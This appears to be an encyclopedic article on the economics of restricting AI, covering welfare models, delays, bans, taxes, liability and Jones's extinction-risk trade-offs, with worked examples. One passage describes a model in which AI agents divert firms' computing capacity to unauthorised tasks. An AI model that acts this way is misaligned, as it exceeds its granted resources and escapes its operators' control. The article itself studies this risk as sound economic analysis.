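# The economics of restricting artificial intelligence: when do limits on AI development raise or lower welfare?

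## What does an economic model weigh when AI is restricted?

The economics of restricting artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of whether people end up better or worse off when a government slows, caps, taxes, tests or bans the development or use of AI. Economists use small mathematical models to weigh AI's benefits, such as extra output, better medicine and new knowledge, against the harms its makers do not pay for, which range from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. They then compare what firms would do without rules with what would be best for everyone, and work out whether a given rule narrows the gap.

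The ideas behind these models are older than AI. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou observed that industrialists care about the private return on their operations, not the social return, so self-interest allocates resources badly when the two differ. In the 1970s, environmental economists began to account for time and ignorance. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop land that cannot be restored afterwards, when people may later learn more about its value. Other economists worked out how much weight to give rare disasters in a decision, and why firms do too little research when others can build on their discoveries.

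By 2019 economists had modelled how privacy, trade and liability policies affect the adoption of AI. Two often-cited models appeared in 2023, the year of a public call to pause the training of large AI systems. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled a society that adopts a risky technology gradually while it learns about the harm. They noted that the earlier models did not focus on this learning. They also found little economic analysis of a slowdown and called their own model a first attempt. A few months later, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighed faster growth against the chance of human extinction.

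### The basic terms

*Social welfare* is the sum, discounted over time, of what everyone affected gains and loses. For an AI coding tool it would include the developer's profit, the hours that users save, the wages that some programmers lose and the losses of people whom criminals rob with the tool's help. Acemoglu and Lensman write it as

V = E ∫ e^(−ρt) [Y(t) − D(t)] dt

where Y(t) is output at time t, D(t) is the damage that the technology does, and E stands for the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The symbol ρ is the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which the model reduces the weight of future gains and losses. At 5% a year, a gain of 100 next year counts as 95 today, and a cure worth 100 that AI delivers in fifty years counts as less than 9. A catastrophe in fifty years shrinks by the same factor.

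The *planner* is an imagined decision-maker who maximises social welfare. Economists use the planner's choice as the benchmark for judging markets and rules. The *first best* is the outcome the planner would choose if limited only by technology and knowledge. The *unregulated equilibrium* is the outcome when firms and users pursue their own interests and no rule is in force. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), for instance, a developer decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or try it out on a few users first. Each household buys the algorithm if the benefit, minus the harm the household expects to suffer, at least equals the price. Households ignore the effects of their own use on others, for example when an AI-driven feed polarises public opinion.

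That uncounted effect is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give the example of households near data centres. The utility AEP Ohio told its residential customers to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) shows how an externality makes the market outcome differ from the first best. In its model, a firm chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on reducing its losses from cyberattacks. For each dollar the firm loses, outsiders lose another e dollars, so the planner multiplies the firm's loss by (1 + e) and deploys no more AI than the firm would, and in some cases none.

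Externalities can also be positive. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that early inventors make later breakthroughs possible but do not collect the profit from them. A market can therefore produce too much harm and too little research at the same time, and a rule against the harm may reduce research further.

Most models represent the risk of disaster with a *hazard rate*, the probability per year that a disaster strikes, given that none has struck yet. If the rate h stays constant, the chance of no disaster in T years is e^(−hT). If AI systems able to help with biological weapons carried a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of a disaster would be about 9.5% over ten years and 39% over fifty.

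*Irreversibility* means that nobody can fully withdraw a deployed technology once harm appears. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can copy published weights and the developer cannot recall them, so Commey subtracts a separate one-time loss from social welfare when a developer publishes them.

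*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Acemoglu and Lensman mention chatbots in secondary schools, which teachers may be unable to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. A school authority that delays chatbots for a year can still allow them later, and the value of keeping that option depends on what the authority finds out in the meantime.

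### An example: release, wait or ban

Suppose a developer has finished an AI system that would bring $100 million in benefits, all of which the developer collects. There is a 20% chance that the system also causes $800 million in harm, perhaps because criminals use it to empty bank accounts. The developer bears a quarter of any harm, or $200 million. Assume at first that the only choice is to release the system now or shelve it for good.

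The developer's expected payoff is 100 − 0.2 × 200 = +60, so it releases the system. Society's expected payoff is 100 − 0.2 × 800 = −60. A permanent ban yields 0, so under these assumptions the planner bans the system.

A third choice is for everyone to wait a year, after which the planner learns whether the system is safe and releases it only if it is.

| Choice | System is safe (probability 0.8) | System is harmful (probability 0.2) | Expected value to society |
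|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −700 | −60 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +95 | 0 | +76 |

The 95 in the bottom row is 100 discounted for one year at 5%, and 0.8 × 95.2 gives about 76. Waiting therefore has a higher expected value than either release or a ban. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, measures option value as the expected value of waiting minus that of the better immediate commitment. Here that is 76 − 0 = 76. The calculation doesn't assume that the planner dislikes risk, since it uses only averages.

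Whether the planner should wait depends on the probability of harm, p. Releasing now is worth 100 − 800p and waiting is worth (1 − p) × 95.2, so the two are equal when p is about 0.7%. Below that, the planner should release at once, because the year's delay loses more than the small chance of avoiding harm is worth. A planner who could not wait would release at any p below 12.5%. Between 0.7% and 12.5%, immediate release does more good than harm on average, but waiting is worth more. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the same reading of Arrow and Fisher's result against critics, arguing that irreversibility lowers the value of acting now but that the action may still be worth taking.

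The value of a year's delay depends on what the planner learns during it. If the planner learns nothing, release is still worth −60 at the end of the year, so the planner shelves the system and does no better than under a ban. If there is an even chance of learning the truth during the year, and the planner cannot wait a second year, the delay is worth 38. If p were 10% instead, release now would be worth 20, and waiting a year without learning anything would reduce that to 19.

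### The restrictions that economists model

Each restriction changes a different part of such a calculation. The right-hand column below applies it to the example with p at 20%.

| Restriction | What changes in the model | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The date on which benefits and harms begin, and what people know by then | Society's −60 becomes +76 if the year reveals the truth |
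| Ban | Use falls to zero, and benefits and harms with it | −60 becomes 0 |
| Cap on scale | Use has an upper limit, which may rise as evidence arrives | With a tenth of the users, −60 becomes −6 |
| Tax | The developer pays for each release or use, whatever happens later | A tax of 120 turns the developer's +60 into −60 |
| Liability | The developer pays a larger share of the harm after it occurs | A share of 100% turns the developer's +60 into −60 |
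| Required testing | A small trial comes before full release | A trial on 1% of users costs 0.6 on average |
| Licence | The regulator's estimate of the danger decides, in place of the developer's | The regulator refuses on an estimate of 20%, or asks for a trial |
| Charge on computing capacity | An input becomes dearer, so firms install less of it | The developer builds a smaller system or none |

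The rows for caps and trials assume that benefits and harms grow in proportion to the number of users. The tax of 120 is a *Pigouvian tax*, which equals the harm that a decision does to others (0.75 × 800 × 0.2 = 120).

Tax and liability have the same effect in the table only because the developer and the regulator agree that p is 20%. A developer who believes p is 2% expects 100 − 0.02 × 800 = +84 under full liability and releases the system, but the fixed tax of 120 would still stop the release. If the regulator's estimate is the wrong one, the tax blocks a system that should have been released. Guerreiro and colleagues base their case for testing and approval on this kind of disagreement. By contrast, Gans (2024) finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability outperforms restrictions imposed in advance in many scenarios.

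A prohibition can be modeled as an extreme tax. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) define a *speed limit* as a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period. They describe it as a tax of zero below the cap and infinity above it. A ban is a cap at zero, and a delay is a cap at zero that the regulator later lifts.

In two recent models, the effect of a restriction can depend on when it is imposed or which industry it covers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a one-month pause lowers total risk if it comes early in a period of rapid AI progress but raises it near the end, because people spend the late pause exposed to a model that is already dangerous. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) examines a charge on the computing capacity that firms give to AI agents, when those agents may divert some of it to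 unauthorised tasks. In an example with two industries, a small charge raises welfare when it falls on one industry and lowers it when it falls on the other.

### What the answer turns on

Changing the example one assumption at a time shows the five things that the conclusions of larger models depend on: who bears the harm, what people can undo, how people gain knowledge, what rivals do, and how a society weighs gains against lives.

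Commey writes a laboratory's payoff as π − χJ, its profit minus the share χ of the discounted harm J that falls on the laboratory itself. In the example χ is 0.25, and the developer would no longer want to release the system if χ passed 0.625. Raising χ to 1 can make developers abandon systems that would benefit society, because developers rarely collect the whole benefit. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of harm and is worth 100 − 80 = +20 to society, but its developer collects only half of the 100. Under full liability the developer expects 50 − 80 = −30 and abandons the system. Bryan and Teodoridis similarly warn that firms innovate too little if liability is too strong.

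Suppose next the developer could recall a harmful system before it did any damage. Immediate release would then be worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, more than the 76 from waiting. If recalls fail half the time, immediate release is worth 10. The planner should choose it over waiting only if fewer than about three recalls in a hundred fail. Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Bryan and Teodoridis note that by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission had begun to accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts". In their account, such rules helped lock the world into light-water reactors, which experts even then did not consider the most promising design for efficiency or safety.

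The example assumed *learning by waiting*, in which people find out about harms over time even if they barely use the technology. Fisher and Hanemann also consider cases in which only development reveals the harms, now called *learning by doing*, and accept that these strengthen the argument for some early development. The value of a trial then depends on how much use is needed to reveal the harm. If a trial on 1% of users is enough, it loses 0.6 and leaves the planner with an expected value of about 75.6, almost as much as free knowledge would. If only full release reveals the harm, the trial is useless. Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning by waiting, Guerreiro and colleagues assume learning from trials, and Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both.

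Competition explains why a developer might not wait voluntarily. If the developer in the example will learn in a year whether its system is harmful, it also does better to wait, with an expected payoff of 76 instead of 60. But if a competitor would use that year to take more than about 21 of the 100, the developer does better to release now. Even without competitors, a developer that puts the chance of harm below about 4.5% gains nothing by its own estimate from waiting. Competition changes the planner's calculation too, because a domestic ban prevents little of the harm when a foreign firm is about to release an equivalent system. Commey similarly argues that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a substitute, who may include the people who defend computer networks.

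Finally, the example measured all gains and losses in one unit, although a harm of 800 could consist of stolen money or of deaths. To add the two, economists use the *value of a year of life*, measured in years of a person's consumption. Jones puts it at about six in the United States today, based on roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. If one unit in the example is one person's yearly consumption, a harm of 800 corresponds at that rate to 133 lost years of life. At a value of ten, the same deaths would count as a harm of 1,333, and immediate release would be worth −167 instead of −60. In the models that Jones considers, the value rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. If the benefits of AI are longer lives, gains and losses can both be counted in years of life, and the value no longer affects the comparison.

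## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Once economists have valued a year of life, they can compare faster growth with a risk of human extinction. Jones makes this comparison with two small models. In the first, a planner decides how long to run an advanced AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the second, the planner decides whether to accept a single gamble in return for faster growth and perhaps longer lives. Neither model includes firms, so both describe the socially optimal choice rather than what a market would do. In this framework, a limit on AI can raise welfare only if developers would otherwise take more risk than the planner.

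### How long to run the AI

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. If each of N people gets utility u(c) a year and the discount rate is ρ, the planner chooses T to maximise

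e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer raises consumption by a fraction g. Each person gains g × c × u′(c) from this, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. With probability δ, each person also loses u(c), the whole utility of being alive. The planner stops when the two are equal, and dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the rule

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

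The population and the discount rate cancel out, so the planner compares the value of a year of life, v(c), with the ratio of AI's growth benefit to its danger. In the United States today, v(c) is about six. The planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for v(c) to reach that ratio.

Jones sets g at 10%, five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years, and δ at 1%, a number that he says he made up for illustration. The ratio is then 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function,

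u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

in which γ is risk aversion and ū is a constant that makes v(c) equal six today. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c.

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is ū − 1/c and a year of life is worth ūc − 1 times annual consumption. That multiple is 6 today, so ū is 7. It reaches 10 when c = 11/7, a 57% rise in consumption. At 10% growth this takes 4.5 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is about 4%.

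With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. So the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. Jones does not report results for γ = 1.5, so the table adds a row calculated with the same formulas.

| Risk aversion γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of running | Total extinction risk |
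|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8√c − 2 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The threshold is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, or 10% divided by six. Risk aversion affects only when the planner stops, while the value of life also affects whether the planner starts. If a year of life were worth ten years of today's consumption, a yearly risk of 1% would be enough to keep the AI off.

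### Why risk aversion matters so much

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, the ceiling is 7 and an average American's utility today is 6, which is already six-sevenths of what infinite consumption could bring. A 55-fold rise in consumption would lift utility from 6 to 6.98. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and the same rise would lift it from 6 to 10. The planner risks losing 6 in both cases, but could gain 4 with logarithmic utility and less than 1 with γ = 2.

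The utility function includes the constant ū because the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative when γ is above 1. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so without a positive constant every living person would be worse off than the dead.

With γ = 2, running the AI for the optimal 4.5 years raises expected welfare by only 1.4% compared with never running it. In the logarithmic case, the gain is 12%.

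The simple model favors AI by assuming that incomes stop growing when the AI is off. If incomes instead grow by 2% a year without AI, growth and risk arrive year by year, and the planner discounts at 2%, the planner would run the AI for 10 years instead of 40 under logarithmic utility. With γ = 2, the planner would not start unless the yearly extinction risk was below about 0.6%, because ordinary growth will eventually bring most of the same utility without the danger.

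### A single gamble

Jones's second model includes this ordinary growth. Adopting AI now carries a one-time risk δ, which strikes immediately or not at all. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster for ever, and the yearly mortality rate m may fall as well. Births add people at a rate b. With today's consumption again equal to 1, welfare per person alive today is

U = ū/r + 1/(1−γ) × 1/(r + (γ−1)g), where r = ρ − b + m

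Here r is an effective discount rate. It rises with impatience and mortality and falls with births, because more births mean more people to enjoy the future. The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

In Jones's main case, r and growth without AI are both 2%. With γ = 2, welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare rises to 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones also considers a *singularity*, which he defines as consumption becoming infinite immediately. That raises welfare only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%.

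| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that economists usually use higher values of γ.

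*American Economic Review: Insights* published the model as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), give the published results for acceptable risk as 33% with logarithmic utility, "2% or less" with γ of 2 or 3, and 25% with γ = 3 if AI halves mortality. The 33% and 25% figures match the 2023 working paper after rounding. The "2% or less" figure fits γ = 3 but not γ = 2, for which the working paper's formula gives 4.9%. Jones used 4% as the starting figure when he spoke to Gilson (2024) for *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, so the 2% in the slides looks like loose rounding rather than a revised result.

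### Why longer lives change the answer

In the model, halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, this raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of that 29% comes from the longer lives, since the acceptable risk would still be about 26% if AI halved mortality without raising growth.

Extra years of life still add to people's utility when they are so close to its ceiling that extra consumption adds little. Someone who wants to be alive in thirty years loses as much by dying of cancer as by dying from AI, so a fall in one risk can offset a rise in the other. In the formula, lower mortality cuts r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted number of years that people live by a third. That alone justifies a risk of up to 25%, and the cutoff approaches 25% as γ rises and extra consumption ceases to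 matter. If AI cut mortality by only a tenth and raised growth to 10%, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be about 10%, twice the cutoff from faster growth alone.

A lower discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. If AI brings infinite consumption but no change in mortality, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. The lower rate gives much more weight to the long future that extinction would destroy, and ordinary growth would have made most people in that future rich anyway. In this case, the cutoff approaches zero as r does. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the discounted number of years lived is eleven times as large if AI succeeds.

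Much of that last result comes from population growth. The birth rate per person stays the same in the model, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones gives a second example to show that the conclusion doesn't depend on this. If a fixed number of people are born each year and the planner does not discount, doubling life expectancy doubles the population only once. The conclusion still holds, but the justified risk is at most 50%, down from 91%. The example also treats a person's 150th year as being as valuable as the 50th. If the value of a life rose only with the square root of its length, the 50% would become 29%.

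The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, points out that an AI able to double lifespans could presumably change birth rates too. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable extinction risk rises from 30% to 52%. If each extra person adds less to welfare than the last, the 52% falls to 36% when welfare is logarithmic in population, and to 8% when the function is more sharply curved. The 36% depends on counting today's population as 1, and the choice of unit matters when extinction has a utility of zero. If people were counted individually, doubling population growth would hardly change the logarithm of several billion, so the extra people would justify very little risk.

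In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) takes the health argument further by counting only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a superintelligence could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years left on average. If x is the risk that it kills everyone, launching it raises expected years of life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If people would have only 60 years left instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

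These limits fall quickly if future years count for less. With a constant yearly risk of death and a 3% discount rate, the 97% limit falls to 44% and the 33% limit falls to 15%. A lower discount rate always raises the limit in this calculation because people not yet born have no weight.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The level of utility matters as much as its curvature. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a similar choice in which AI would raise growth to 30% and the planner has a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%. They find that the planner should accept a one-time extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. Jones's method gives a cutoff of about 16% with the same growth and discount rates.

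The gap comes from how the two papers value life. Jones chooses the constant in the utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the subsistence level of consumption, which they set to 1. Setting today's consumption to 47,000 reproduces their cutoffs. This means that people today consume 47,000 times the subsistence level, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. The figure would be reasonable if it were in dollars per year. If people today consumed 100 times the subsistence level, the cutoff would be 6%.

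The same difference affects Growiec and Prettner's results for delayed extinction. They find that if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner should accept it only if the end came at least 196 years after AI took control. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, the minimum would be 63 years. Their results still agree qualitatively with Jones's, because tolerance for risk collapses once γ passes 1. With logarithmic utility, their cutoff is 45%.

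Jones assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the separate deaths of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this view would lower the cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, distinguish the two because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. In their model, selfish people discount the future for both their own mortality and the risk of extinction, while a family that keeps its size constant through births discounts only for extinction.

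How much worse a given chance of extinction is than the deaths of the same share of the population depends on what is assumed about births. In Jones's second model, every person has the same birth rate, so each death also removes that person's descendants, and the two losses are equally bad. If instead the number of births each year stays the same after the deaths, lives last 100 years and the planner discounts at 1%, the chance of extinction is 2.7 times as bad.

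Some people would also count the end of human history as a loss in itself. If that loss were as large as all the welfare that the planner expects without AI, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, or from 29% to 17% with halved mortality. However, Alexandrie and Eden find in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that, in standard population models, other interventions also have lasting benefits and can be at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk.

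People who consume different amounts would also disagree with the planner's cutoff. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, someone who consumes twice the American average would accept a one-time risk of 2.4%, and someone who consumes half the average would accept 10%. Jones expects poorer countries to accept more risk for the same reason. But the formula fails for the very poor. With γ = 2, utility is negative below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which would mean that people living on less are better off dead. A utility function fitted to American estimates of the value of life therefore cannot give a cutoff for the whole world.

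The people who make these decisions may also have unusual preferences. Jones told Gilson that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. In the simple model, if a developer has logarithmic utility and everyone else has a γ of 2, the developer wants to run the AI for 40 years and everyone else wants to stop after four and a half. A rule that stopped the AI after four and a half years would cut the total risk from 33% to 4%. This conflict arises even if the developer weighs all lives equally, because the developer values extra consumption more highly than other people do.

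Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, raises the related objection that Bostrom's argument leaves out both consent and future generations, whom many people care about. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, and expects most people to refuse to risk everyone's death for the chance of living to 1,000. That prediction is a guess, not based on a survey, but if it is right, the limit on risk that people would agree to is far below the one that maximises their life expectancy.

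Jones's models also leave out ways of making AI safer. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and to apply the cutoffs only when such work can no longer help. Safety work could be very valuable. Jones later calculated that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person.

Finally, the planner in these models knows the risk from the start and learns nothing more about it. Suppose that γ = 2 and the AI in the simple model is equally likely to be safe or to carry a yearly risk of 2%, so the average risk is still 1%. A planner whose only evidence is humanity's continued survival should run the AI for about five years, which raises expected welfare by 1.5%. A planner who could learn beforehand whether the AI is safe would run a safe one indefinitely and never start a dangerous one. This would raise expected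 welfare by 8.3%, so the information adds 6.8 percentage points, more than four times the gain from running the AI without it.

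## Does slowing AI reduce the total risk or only postpone it?

In Jones's models, waiting does not make AI safer. People who want to slow AI down usually believe that researchers could use the extra time to find and fix dangers. Others argue that slowing down only prolongs the dangerous period. Economists have modelled both views, and which one is right depends partly on whether risk builds up over time or comes with each new advance.

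### Risk per year and risk per advance

*State risk* builds up for as long as people live with a dangerous technology. Nuclear stockpiles carry this risk because every year brings another chance of war. *Transition risk* comes from each new advance, such as training a model whose abilities nobody yet knows. It depends on how many advances people make, not on how long they take.

Suppose AI must pass through a dangerous stage before it becomes safe. The stage carries either a state risk of 0.5% a year or a transition risk of 1% for each of ten advances. The table shows the total risk, with and without safety work that gradually halves the remaining danger every 20 years.

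| Path | State risk | Transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cross in 20 years, no safety work | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Cross in 40 years, no safety work | 18% | 9.6% |
| Cross in 20 years, with safety work | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Cross in 40 years, with safety work | 10.3% | 5.3% |
| Wait 20 years, then cross in 20, with safety work | 3.5% | 3.6% |

If the risk is transitional, speed affects it only by changing how much safety work people do in the meantime. If it is state risk, moving through the dangerous stage more slowly raises the total, even with the safety work. The last row has the lowest risk of both kinds because the extra 20 years pass before the dangerous stage begins. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how dangerous the technology already is when the delay starts.

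### Growth that pays for safety

In a 2020 working paper, Aschenbrenner argued that slower growth could make extinction more likely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that inventors in Aschenbrenner's model can work on ordinary or safety technology, and that a richer society puts more effort into safety. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing that. Faster growth would raise the yearly risk at first but shorten the dangerous period.

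Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument with a simpler model. Technology A grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a share x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption C and the hazard rate δ are then

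C = A × x and δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. In their main example α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles too. But the planner could instead halve x, which would leave consumption where it was and cut the hazard to half its old level. Better technology is dangerous in this model, but it also makes safety more affordable.

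Whether the planner buys that safety depends on risk aversion, γ. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

where v is the value of humanity's future. The left side is the utility gained from a small percentage rise in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the risk that comes with it. When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people grow richer, while v approaches a ceiling. The hazard must therefore fall. With γ = 1.5, it eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. This is the same diminishing value of consumption that makes Jones's planner cautious.

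While people are poor, the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises with technology, but later it falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as an economy grows. When they set growth and the discount rate at 2%, γ at 1.5 and today's hazard at 0.1% a year, the hazard rises for about another 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

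If technology suddenly leaped ahead by ten years, the yearly hazard would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, but the chance of long-term survival would increase by 0.7 percentage points because humanity would skip ten years of risk. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill at today's level would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 points. A permanent standstill would eventually make catastrophe certain, since the hazard would never fall. Ten-year changes have small effects because the hazard, after its peak, declines by only about 0.4% a year in the long run, so most of the danger lies far in the future.

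### When faster growth raises the risk

The argument assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves at its own pace. The hazard after t years is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2). The first factor is the danger from technology, and the second is the protection from policies and tools that do not depend on that technology. If k is 0.5, the chance of survival is 14%. If faster technological progress raises k to 0.8, the chance falls to 0.7%, and at k = 1 catastrophe becomes certain. A policy that speeds up AI but not regulation or safety research could resemble this case more than the balanced acceleration in the main model.

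The result also depends on the risk being state risk. An online commenter on Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the yearly risk should fall almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner address this by letting the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time exposed to it, so the total risk is unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and doubles the total.

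Under optimal safety policy, a brief acceleration can lower the total risk even when ζ is above 1. Once the planner is sacrificing consumption for safety, ζ only has to be below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values above. One reason is that a single safety measure can cover several experiments, as wastewater monitoring does for pandemics. This reason doesn't apply to equipment that every laboratory must buy separately. In the paper's example, today's society is not yet sacrificing consumption for safety, so the stricter limit of 1 applies for now.

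In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which growth rate minimises the total risk. They conclude that it is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage that *Strategy* (2026) quotes from this version explains that the safest rate can be finite when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. Suppose that, at the current speed, state risk contributes 0.02 to the cumulative hazard and transition risk contributes 0.08, with ζ = 2. At speed s, measured relative to today's, the total is

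0.02/s + 0.08s

Halving the speed lowers the total risk from 0.10 to 0.08, its minimum. Slowing to a quarter of today's speed brings it back to 0.10, and slowing to a tenth raises it to about 0.21. So a moderate slowdown can reduce risk even when a severe one would increase it.

Richer societies may also fail to buy more safety. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls fast enough for humanity to survive indefinitely, and faster growth can bring the catastrophe forward. If β is no larger than α, better technology cannot make people safer unless they consume less. Governments may also choose badly. A reader argued in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that fear of being conquered can drive people to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, which they do not present as a case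 against regulating how people use risky technologies.

Another objection, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that the case for speed may fail if advanced AI creates a very high peak of risk. A high peak alone does not refute the model, since crossing it quickly still shortens the time in danger. But people have a good reason to wait if the risk is still low and they can use the time to lower the peak.

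### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Society can also make AI safer by spending more on safety work without delaying anything. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what share of income, s, should go to reducing its risk. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which this risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and consumption per person is $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. With a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, society should spend about 1.8% of GDP. Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

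In the full model, there is a single risk of extinction, ten years from now, with a probability of 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and 29.5% if the planner also values one future generation as large as today's population. Across 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, the best share averages 8.1% and is zero in a third of them.

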